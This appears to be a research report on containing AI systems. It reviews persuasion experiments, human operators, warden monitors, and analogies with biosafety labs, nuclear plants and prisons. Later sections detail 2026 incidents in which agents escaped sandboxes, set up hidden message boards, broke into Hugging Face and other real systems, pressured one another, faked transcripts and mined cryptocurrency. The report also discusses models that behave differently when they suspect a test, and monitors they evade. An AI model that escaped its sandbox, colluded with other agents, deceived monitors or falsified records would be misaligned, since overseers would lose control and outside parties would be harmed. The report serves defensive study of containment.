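The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, close to zero. An AI company that tests only whether its model can change opinions could therefore misjudge how well the model can get people to act.

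Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who did. If the same holds for confinement, the operator most at risk is one who already partly believes that the AI deserves more freedom. A group could ask about this when choosing staff, though their views may change once they work with the AI.

Giving money is a somewhat more demanding test than signing a petition. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

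Giving up a pound or an email address is a much smaller sacrifice than risking a career. These experiments support the view that today's models can influence what ordinary people do when the action requires little of them and looks respectable. This is most relevant to requests that an operator could grant without feeling that she was breaking a rule, such as running an extra test or opening one more folder.

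### People who took an AI's side

People have also acted on an AI's behalf outside experiments. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing the company's language model LaMDA for offensive output when he came to believe that it was sentient. In 2022 he published conversations with it and looked for a lawyer to represent it. He said LaMDA had asked him to find one. Google said the evidence did not support his belief, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

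Lemoine's case is closer to confinement than any of the persuasion experiments, because he was a trained insider whose actions got him fired. It shows that an AI can have this effect on an operator even if nobody designed it to persuade or has shown that it had a plan. But LaMDA gained no access. It stayed on Google's computers, and the company's control over them never depended on Lemoine.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people found unusually warm, had many more supporters. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, and users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Users campaigned again when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the company went ahead, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

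The campaigners were customers asking for a product they valued, and many described it as a companion. Their success in 2025 shows that attachment to a model can change a company's decision about whether to keep running it. Their success is not evidence that GPT-4o tried to bring this about, since people also campaign against the cancellation of popular television series.

Both cases are highly self-selected. The public knows about Lemoine because he went to the press, but nobody reports on a tester who talks to a model for months without being won over. Estimating a rate from his case would require knowing how many people had similar conversations. The GPT-4o campaigners came from a user base of hundreds of millions, in which many people will have even a very rare reaction. A laboratory with five operators might never see such a reaction unless its AI was trying to cause one.

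### More operators, or different ones

The simplest safeguard against an AI persuading its operator is to require several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggested versions of his game with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to try them. A related idea is to add a second gatekeeper who only reads the transcript and whose existence is hidden from both the AI and the first gatekeeper. The AI then could not adapt its arguments to that person or control the pace of the conversation.

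Having several operators adds little protection if the same argument persuades all of them. The persuasion experiments suggest this could happen, since the AI outdid the human persuaders on all ten policy issues and in nearly every group of participants the researchers examined.

Adding operators also increases the number of people who could act alone. If each has a 1% chance of secretly doing the AI a favour, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one person in a team of ten will. Lemoine did not need a colleague's approval to publish his conversations. Joint approval therefore works best for actions that a machine can block until everyone has agreed, such as switching on a network port. It is much less effective at protecting a recipe that any one operator could memorise.

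Rotating operators would limit how long the AI has with each person. Opinions decayed over several months, which suggests that time away from the AI would help, and operators who leave after a few weeks are less likely to grow attached to it. But Claude's influence weakened as quiz takers gained experience of its bad advice, so rotation could replace an operator who has learned to distrust the AI with one who has not. Rotation also brings more people into contact with the AI, a drawback it shares with larger teams.

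As a compromise, experienced operators could move to reviewing transcripts and warn their replacements. None of the persuasion experiments tested this arrangement, and a reviewer who reads everything the AI writes is still exposed to its influence.

### Limiting what the AI can say

The group could forbid some subjects, such as the AI's confinement or the operator's private life. This would rule out most of what happens in the box game. It would not have prevented the request for the home folder in the hidden-goal experiment, because file permissions are a normal subject when someone is setting up a website. An operator may also have a legitimate reason to raise a forbidden subject, such as needing to ask the AI about its restrictions while investigating a security fault.

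A limit on the length and speed of answers is easier to enforce, since a program can count words and hold back a reply without understanding it. It also has better experimental support than the other restrictions. Limiting the AI to about 55 words every 90 seconds removed its lead over the coached debaters. The AI was still not harmless, because the coached debaters themselves shifted opinions by nearly ten points.

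The limit also has a drawback, as participants rated how much they had learned from the restricted AI about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than from the unrestricted one.

### Automated readers

Wachowiak and colleagues tested the use of a second language model, which they call a warden, to read the conversation and privately warn the user when it detects manipulation. The warden cannot block messages or see the AI's private reasoning, and the user still conducts the conversation and makes the decision. With a warden, the AI with a hidden goal succeeded 30.4% of the time, compared with 65.4% without one. In the file-access scenario, its success rate fell by 39 percentage points.

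The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it watched. In the simulated conversations, even wardens much less capable than their opponents reduced the success of manipulation by about 21 points on average. This is some evidence against Green's worry that a warden must be nearly as intelligent as its prisoner. Noticing that someone is being steered toward one product may take less intelligence than doing the steering.

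But the warden faced an ordinary model instructed to pursue a goal, not one trained to get past this warden. In the MONA loan experiment, a model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which shows that training can produce messages that a monitor reads and lets through. The warden did worst in the hiring scenario, where it had to distinguish an honest discussion of two candidates from a biased one. It lowered the AI's success by 19 points in that scenario, a difference that was not statistically significant.

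The warden's false alarms also caused harm. When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden reduced the share of users who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points. If one conversation in 1,000 involved an AI with a hidden goal, a warden with these results would prevent about 350 harmful decisions and about 86,000 good ones in a million conversations. That could be worthwhile if each harmful decision released a dangerous AI and each lost good decision only delayed a website, but it would not be worthwhile for everyday advice.

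In some cases the warden hindered honest assistants less than the figure suggests. When users of an honest coding assistant heeded the warden, they generally still offered help, but in a narrower form, such as uploading the files the assistant needed instead of opening the whole folder. The drug group could make this the normal procedure by having the warden suggest the least access the task requires.

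People may also come to rely on the warden. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and an operator who trusts a warden that has missed something may be less careful than an operator with no warden. If the warden is a language model, it also has a channel to the operator that the group needs to control.

### Time to reconsider

A gatekeeper in the box game has to decide while the AI is still talking. A reader commenting on one of the lost games pointed out that a real gatekeeper could say the argument sounds plausible, then sleep on it and consult other people. SoundLogic's experience suggests that this could matter. SoundLogic let Tuxedage out but, when asked later whether that had been the right decision, said no and described going through a phase of wanting to do it.

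A rule that no request takes effect until the next day would give such phases time to pass. The delay would matter little for a decision about network access, but it would greatly slow an agent that makes hundreds of small requests an hour. It also helps only if the operator spends the time away from the AI and can find the flaw in its argument. If the AI has proposed a molecule whose harm appears after ten years, the operator will probably find the proposal just as convincing the next day.

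## How containment that relies on people has performed in other fields

Experiments on persuasion last minutes or hours, and their participants have little at stake. High-security laboratories, nuclear plants and prisons have relied on trained staff for decades, and people can die when staff make mistakes. These facilities' records show how well barriers work when people have to operate them every day.

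Writing on AI containment already draws on these fields. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models AI confinement on the safety systems of nuclear power plants. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), written after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants. Plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet, but OpenAI had left its models connected to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf said that what counts as safe in a plant is "so different from what big tech considers safe". *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, compares AI companies with biologists, who work under strict regulations when they experiment on dangerous viruses, while no such rules existed to stop AI agents from escaping.

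Laboratories, plants and prisons already have strict rules, and things still get out. This is a reason to doubt the implication of both comparisons that AI companies would do better under stricter rules.

### Infections and escapes from laboratories

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reviews published reports of accidents. It lists 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. In 12 of the escapes, the pathogen got past the laboratory's outer barrier.

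Procedural error was blamed for 69% of the infections, a category that covers known or suspected breaches of safety procedures, poor training and the wrong protective equipment. *Salmonella* Typhimurium caused half of all the infections, many of them in a single American outbreak among students and staff at teaching and clinical laboratories. Procedural error accounted for 150 of the bacterium's 154 cases. Without those 154 cases, the share due to procedural error falls to about 41%. Needle injuries and spills caused many of the other infections, and these are often human mistakes too.

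The review gives a cause for 11 of the 16 escapes. Ten were procedural errors. The other was an engineering failure in England in 2007, when old, damaged drains leaked water containing foot-and-mouth virus. In the largest escape, a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis.

In a case closer to the drug computer, US military laboratories sent live anthrax to other sites after a process meant to kill the bacteria left some alive. Staff sent the parcels by an approved route because they believed the contents were harmless. Stronger walls would not have kept the anthrax in, just as a better shield around the drug computer would not stop the operator from carrying out a toxic recipe she had judged safe.

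People can also enforce a boundary against one hazard and miss another. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts six escapes of the SARS virus from high-security laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In the 2003 Singapore case, a student working on West Nile virus did not know that the samples also contained SARS. Investigators found poor records, defective equipment and too little training. The student exposed 84 people, 25 of whom went into home quarantine, but none fell ill.

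Biosafety specialists recognize that staff can carry a pathogen out of the laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues classify an infected worker unintentionally spreading the disease outside as an external escape. This resembles the wide-boundary claim, but a laboratory can test workers for a virus and isolate anyone infected until they recover, while no test can detect whether an operator has left work with a harmful idea that she believes is good.

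High security still seems to be worth having. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues analysed 1,126 incidents in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (2026). Of these, 81 involved a death and 148 led to an outbreak of at least five cases. Higher-containment laboratories had a protective effect in their regression models, which accounted for the pathogen and other factors.

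### Accidents that nobody reports

These counts include only publicly reported accidents. Blacksell and colleagues warn that theirs may be the "tip of the iceberg", and Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* says few countries require laboratories to report accidents at all. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) reports 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three extra years are unlikely to explain all of the difference, so the total probably depends a good deal on how researchers search.

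Failures that hurt nobody are especially easy to miss. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of releases that the US Centers for Disease Control received from 2004 to 2010. Only 11 involved an infection, and nobody died or infected anyone else. In 2010, 10,639 American workers had approval to handle the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins. If the number was similar in the other years, there was about one reported release a year for every 117 workers and one infection a year for every 6,800. An AI company that counted only harmful escapes could likewise greatly underestimate how often its barriers fail.

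The California Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's Processes and Procedures* (2024) found that the state's prison department had no central source of data on escapes. A missing prisoner is much easier to notice than a message hidden in an AI's output.

### Layered defence in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers assume that equipment and people will sometimes fail, so they put several defences between the radioactive material and the public. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels:

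1. Careful design and construction prevent faults.
2. Control and monitoring systems detect the faults that occur anyway and correct them.
3. Safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. If an accident becomes severe, the staff follow further measures to limit it.
5. If radioactive material gets out, emergency services protect the people nearby.

The report calls the independence of the levels a "key element". Suppose three barriers prevent a release, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for three guards whom an AI tries to persuade. But if a single cause, such as a flood, is behind every failure, all three fail at the same times. The chance of a release is then one in ten, and the second and third barriers add no protection.

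Most real systems are somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that a shared cause disables every barrier at once, and q the chance that a particular barrier fails when there is no shared cause. The chance that all n barriers fail is then

P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

In the table, each barrier still fails on one occasion in ten overall.

| Chance of a shared failure | All of three barriers fail | All of four barriers fail |
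|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared failure makes a complete failure about 11 times as likely as with independent barriers. A fourth barrier then hardly helps. Engineers who tested each barrier separately would measure the same failure rate in every row and miss the problem.

*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database covering countries that operate about half the world's nuclear reactors. The database contains 2,197 events in which a shared cause impaired several similar components, including 173 in which every redundant component failed. A group of emergency diesel generators, which supply backup power, failed completely about once in 200 years of operation.

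Human action in design or operation was the most common cause of complete failures. According to Chatri and colleagues, staff use the same procedure on every component in a group, and often the same people carry it out, so one mistake can affect every component. They suggest having different people test and maintain different components. The drug group could apply this by having one team maintain the network filter and another review the AI's messages. It would gain less by giving both jobs to copies of the same AI model, because they might miss the same problems.

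At Fukushima in 2011, the shared cause of failure came from outside the plant. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International judged that the plant's engineered systems had coped remarkably well with conditions far beyond what they were designed for, but that the tsunami had overwhelmed several defences at once. The IAEA's advisers had warned in 1996 that floods, fires and earthquakes could do this. Their *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) concluded that plants still needed to make their levels of defence more independent. It also noted that small reactors on one site may share a control room, which makes a shared failure more likely.

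### Turchin's model of a boxed AI

Turchin adapts the nuclear levels to AI, also using four. The innermost is a design that is safe in itself. The second limits the AI's ability to improve itself and includes monitors that switch it off at a "treacherous turn", the moment when it starts to work against its owners. The third isolates the AI from the outside world, and the fourth provides ways to stop an AI that has already escaped.

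His plan for the operators also follows nuclear practice: it combines joint approval with supervision and delays. He adds an example from aviation, where pilots typically make several mistakes an hour but a second pilot and other safeguards catch them, so accidents remain very rare.

Turchin calculates that four independent layers, each with a one in ten chance of failing, would all fail only once in 10,000 times. Even weak measures could add up. If each of 30 measures failed nine times out of ten, the chance that they all failed would be

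0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

or about 4%. This again depends on independence. Suppose one AI in ten is capable enough to get past all 30 measures, while each measure still fails nine times out of ten overall. The chance of complete failure then rises to about 13%.

Turchin acknowledges that an agent with enough ability may get through every stage or find a way around them all. He concludes that layers could help contain an AI of roughly human ability but not a superintelligent one, and he recommends using even the human-level AI as rarely as possible. If each use carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, 1,000 uses carry about a 10% chance of at least one.

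Turchin also credits layered defence with preventing any power plant from exploding like a nuclear bomb. The fuel is a large part of the reason, since commercial reactors mostly use uranium with too little of the explosive isotope for a bomb. That protection works even if no guard is alert. An equivalent for AI would be a system that lacks the ability to do catastrophic harm, which is why he puts so much emphasis on limiting the AI's abilities.

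### A prison escape with help from staff

Prisons hold people who want to leave, so their staff face deliberate attempts to get past the barriers. In 2015 two prisoners escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State. The state's inspector general found that the escape was "abetted by the willful, criminal conduct of a civilian employee", as quoted by the television station WTSP. An experienced officer's reckless actions also helped.

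The prison was supposed to have several layers of security. But according to the Associated Press, the inquiry found that staff had failed to search employees' bags, neglected the night counts, searched cells inadequately, and supervised both prisoners and civilian workers poorly. The inquiry blamed chronic complacency as well as the employees who had helped. Complacency weakens every check that the same staff carry out, so several layers can fail together.

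One of the prisoners left his cell at night over about three months. If each night's count had independently stood even a one in ten chance of revealing his absence, the chance of missing him for 90 nights would have been about one in 13,000. It is much more likely that the counts failed for the same reason every night.

The employee had formed a personal relationship with the prisoners, which is more like the attachment some people have felt to AI models than like the box game. A narrow, mechanical check such as a bag search can be useful in such cases because it doesn't require anyone to know whether an employee's loyalties have changed. But someone has to carry out the search, and at Clinton staff often failed to do it.

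Such problems continued after the inquiry. In 2018, the inspector general's office published a follow-up report on surprise inspections of four state prisons. The public broadcaster BTPM (2018) describes officers asleep on duty, unlocked basement doors, and another improper relationship between a civilian worker and a prisoner at Clinton in 2017.

One inquiry into a successful escape shows that several safeguards at a maximum-security prison can fail at once and go unnoticed for months. It cannot establish how often staff help prisoners, because no inquiry is held when an employee refuses.

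### Differences between an AI and what these fields contain

Failure rates measured from accidents would be too low for an AI that wanted to escape, because it could look for the weakest moment or try to bring it about. Pathogens cannot plan like this. The bacteria in Lanzhou did not cause the disinfectant to expire, and a virus cannot wait for a day when the technician is tired. Turchin's aviation example has the same limitation, because the co-pilot is catching honest mistakes that nobody designed to get past a co-pilot.

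Prisoners plan, but they are generally no cleverer than their guards. If they can win over an employee, a more capable AI might do so more easily. However, prisoners also have hands, can use tools, and may spend years among a large staff. An AI behind a screen has none of these advantages unless its operators provide them. The rate at which prisoners escape is therefore a poor guide to how often AIs would, even as a minimum.

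All of these institutions can do their jobs without using ideas that come from what they contain. A power plant supplies electricity, a laboratory publishes what researchers have learned about a virus, and a prison holds people without acting on their suggestions. They can therefore keep almost everything inside. Turchin acknowledges that a very well isolated AI would be good for little besides abstract mathematics. The anthrax shipments are the nearest exception, but a laboratory can at least test a sample for living bacteria, while the drug group has no comparable test for everything that could be wrong with a new molecule.

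Recovery after an escape may be harder for AI as well. Turchin points out that radioactive contamination weakens with distance and time, whereas an escaped AI could gain resources and become more dangerous. An escaped pathogen can also multiply, but the three SARS escapes in the review by Blacksell and colleagues each led to at most 11 known cases. Nuclear planners can prepare shelters, evacuations and iodine tablets for their fifth level of defence, but Vermeer doubted that any existing technical tool would work reliably against an AI that had already spread.

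## What happened when AI companies' test environments failed in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies began reporting that models in tests or training had gained access to computers that the developers had tried to keep them from reaching. These incidents are evidence of where the developers had set boundaries and what they had failed to cover.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, and their one approved connection led to an internal service for installing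 software. OpenAI also intended to keep the agents apart from one another.

That connection gave the agents more access than OpenAI intended. The service, Artifactory, could itself fetch software from the internet, and many agents shared the same password for it. Artifactory does not keep one user's activity separate from another's (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents left each other notes in the service, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face using other flaws and login details that people had exposed online.

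In Miller and Shapiro's terms, each agent had permission only to install software, but its authority extended to other agents and the internet. A diagram that included the service's own connections would have shown that an agent might be able to get online.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

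According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. The high failure rate gave Hugging Face little protection because hundreds of agents kept trying and shared what they learned.

### Impossible tasks and a mistaken belief

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

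Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of this improved the agents' scores.

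The agents attacked Hugging Face's servers because they believed that something there could affect their score. For an agent that already had the right answer, nothing there could, so an accurate causal diagram would have shown no incentive to attack. Cohen and colleagues worried about a similar mistaken world-model when they designed BoMAI.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing it, had broken into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. During one of the training runs for the main model involved in the attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks.

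Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but saw it as a way to reach its goal. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in.

OpenAI had given these agents separate tasks and no tool for working together, but some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others recruited them, looking for agents with little working time left and sometimes pressing them hard. Agents that take such risks for a group are a problem for the low-bandwidth oracle, which is safe only if each AI cares about nothing beyond the reward for its next answer. OpenAI believes the agents learned to cooperate from other training, in which agents did have a tool for it.

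### What OpenAI's staff noticed

The first message-board note OpenAI found dates from 12 May, when an agent in training asked whether any other agent had a missing file. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders found that agents in the ExploitGym test were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this decision when OpenAI's report came out.

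The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared password and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had regained internet access and started a new message board.

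The decisive alert came on 19 July, 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the service. It was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI's staff connected these break-ins to the attack on Hugging Face, which had cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI might have found out soon even without the alert, because Hugging Face had also come across OpenAI's service in its investigation.

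OpenAI's alarms worked several times before the attack, but staff did not connect the warnings. The May team saw agents communicating, the June responders saw them exploring the network, and the leaders in July saw a damaged service. The early signs had caused no obvious harm, like most of the laboratory releases that never infected anyone. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default.

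### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models therefore found real systems without having to break out of the test environment. They mostly took these systems for part of the exercise and broke into them using basic methods.

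In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. It was the newest of the three models, but Anthropic cautions against concluding too much from three isolated incidents.

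Some of these incidents dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed them until the review in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed them either. Trying to send something out from one of the machines before the tests would have revealed the open connection. These incidents are the best evidence that a narrow boundary can fail simply because nobody checks it. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

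The false instruction may have made matters worse, because a model that believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat every company it finds as fictional. Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if it had told them they had internet access.

### Other incidents during the year

In April, Anthropic disclosed that a version of Mythos had escaped a sandbox. Booth recounts that a researcher received an email from the model while having lunch in a park. According to Anthropic's published account, the test had instructed the model to try to escape and message the researcher. But the model also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

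A training incident described by an Alibaba-affiliated team attracted wide attention in March. The team's agent, ROME, connected from the training servers to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks required neither. The researchers found out when a firewall flagged the unusual traffic.

OpenAI announced stronger controls on 18 August, but another agent got past them on 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. It sent questions to a public chatbot through a network service that OpenAI had not fully restricted. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a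 kill switch failed.

The three best-documented cases compare as follows.

| Incident | Declared boundary | What the AI could reach | Who noticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May–July | Agents isolated from each other and the internet, with one service for installing software | Other agents, the internet, and systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and elsewhere | OpenAI staff saw parts of it from late May; Hugging Face detected the attack; an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause | OpenAI removed the service from this environment, added network controls and expanded monitoring |
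| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, from April | No internet access | The internet and three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a review in late July | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and planned closer monitoring and stricter checks on partners |
| OpenAI's search task, September | No internet access | A public chatbot | OpenAI | OpenAI paused training until it had closed the gap and tested the system again |

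By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other cases, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, according to Kahn. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for raising safety problems internally. The Center for AI Safety writes that Meta found similar break-ins by its own models. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

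Most of these counts omit the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, but Anthropic's review found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. That rate applies only to the tests Anthropic reviewed, and most of those tests may never have given a model a reason to look outside the test environment.

### The case that the boundary was too narrow

One reading of the Hugging Face incident is that OpenAI confined too little. It confined each agent but relied on a shared service that passed messages between the agents and made internet requests for them. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, OpenAI should also have confined that service and anything the service called that OpenAI could not trust.

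This supports drawing a larger boundary, but it does not show that the boundary has to include people. OpenAI's agents got out through computers, accounts and network connections, all of which engineers could have listed. The staff misjudged the alerts for their own reasons, and there is no sign that an agent persuaded anyone at OpenAI to let it out.

Agents sometimes try to manipulate people. The newsletter techletters describes tests with internet access in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The agents in the Hugging Face attack may not have targeted people because it was easier to escape through the machines. If so, better technical barriers could give later agents more reason to target people.

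The agents also pressured each other. In OpenAI's account, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A developer that shields people from an AI's arguments could still leave other AIs exposed to them. Here the narrow boundary OpenAI had declared would have been enough if it had actually kept the agents apart.

### The case that OpenAI enforced a sound boundary badly

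The other reading is that OpenAI's plan was reasonable but its engineers did not carry it out. They gave many agents the same password and connected them to a service that could reach the internet. Staff also let the test continue after an alert. Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods would have prevented the break-in fits this evidence well.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines. Two separate layers of network controls limit what those machines can reach, and neither the agents nor a service they have taken over should be able to change these controls. OpenAI is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in the controls, since engineers can accidentally introduce one whenever they change something.

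OpenAI has also extended the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and tests, and the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. The company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the test continued. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason not to pause it.

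The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its improvements. It seems to have been much smaller, and OpenAI published a report on it within five days. Supporters of a narrow boundary could reasonably see this as progress. But the agent had again found a route through a supporting service that its builders had not restricted enough, which suggests listing such routes is harder than OpenAI expected.

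The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts more escapes unless companies deliberately slow down, because AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. Green reached much the same conclusion.

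Poor enforcement explains Anthropic's incidents almost completely, since a single connection test would have exposed the problem. It explains the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and could have escaped even if engineers had configured it exactly as its makers advised. Engineers could have avoided this risk by not connecting the agents to Artifactory, but they would then have needed another way to supply software, such as copying a fixed set of packages into each sandbox beforehand.

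### How much depended on the models

Neither reading explains why the agents were willing to leave. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before it disclosed the attack, says that the company had already paused staff access to a model of this type, built for long tasks, after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. The blog thezvi observes that when this model reached the limits of its sandbox, it seemed to treat trying to get out as part of being persistent.

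After the attack, OpenAI tested how readily models would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. This suggests that a developer can prevent many escapes without changing the boundary.

Relying on this alone would be risky. If the same reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. Those seven might have achieved much less without the others' help, or they might have shared what they found. In July, one agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. The chance that a single agent misbehaves is therefore a poor guide to the risk from thousands that can communicate.

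### Whether developers can see an escape

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, a December article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the companies responded by quickly locking down their systems, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Verma considers this a problem because containment depends on detection.

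Anthropic's incidents support Verma's argument, since they went unnoticed for up to three months. OpenAI's case supports it less directly, because the company's monitoring tools detected the agents in June. More alerts would have helped little unless the people reading them understood the danger. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

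That type of monitoring works only while a model's reasoning shows what the model is doing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers and outside experts have warned that the company's newer model, Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Records of what agents did can also mislead. Because the agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts, they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although every example they saw was a small test. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI models to read most of the material and warn that they may have missed more sophisticated falsification.

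The agents' false records seem to have been meant for the automated scorer, not the staff. But a record that fools a scorer could also fool a person who reads it later. A separate record that the agents couldn't reach, such as a log of network traffic on another machine, would at least give investigators something to compare it with.

### Tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox

Developers can also leave openings in a sandbox on purpose to see whether a model uses them. This measures the model's inclination to leave, not the strength of an ordinary sandbox. If the model suspected it was being tested, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks this inclination.

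A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios, and uses login details or files from outside the sandbox in only 1% of those. In the other 10%, it suspects nothing and uses them 21% of the time. The overall rate would be

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%

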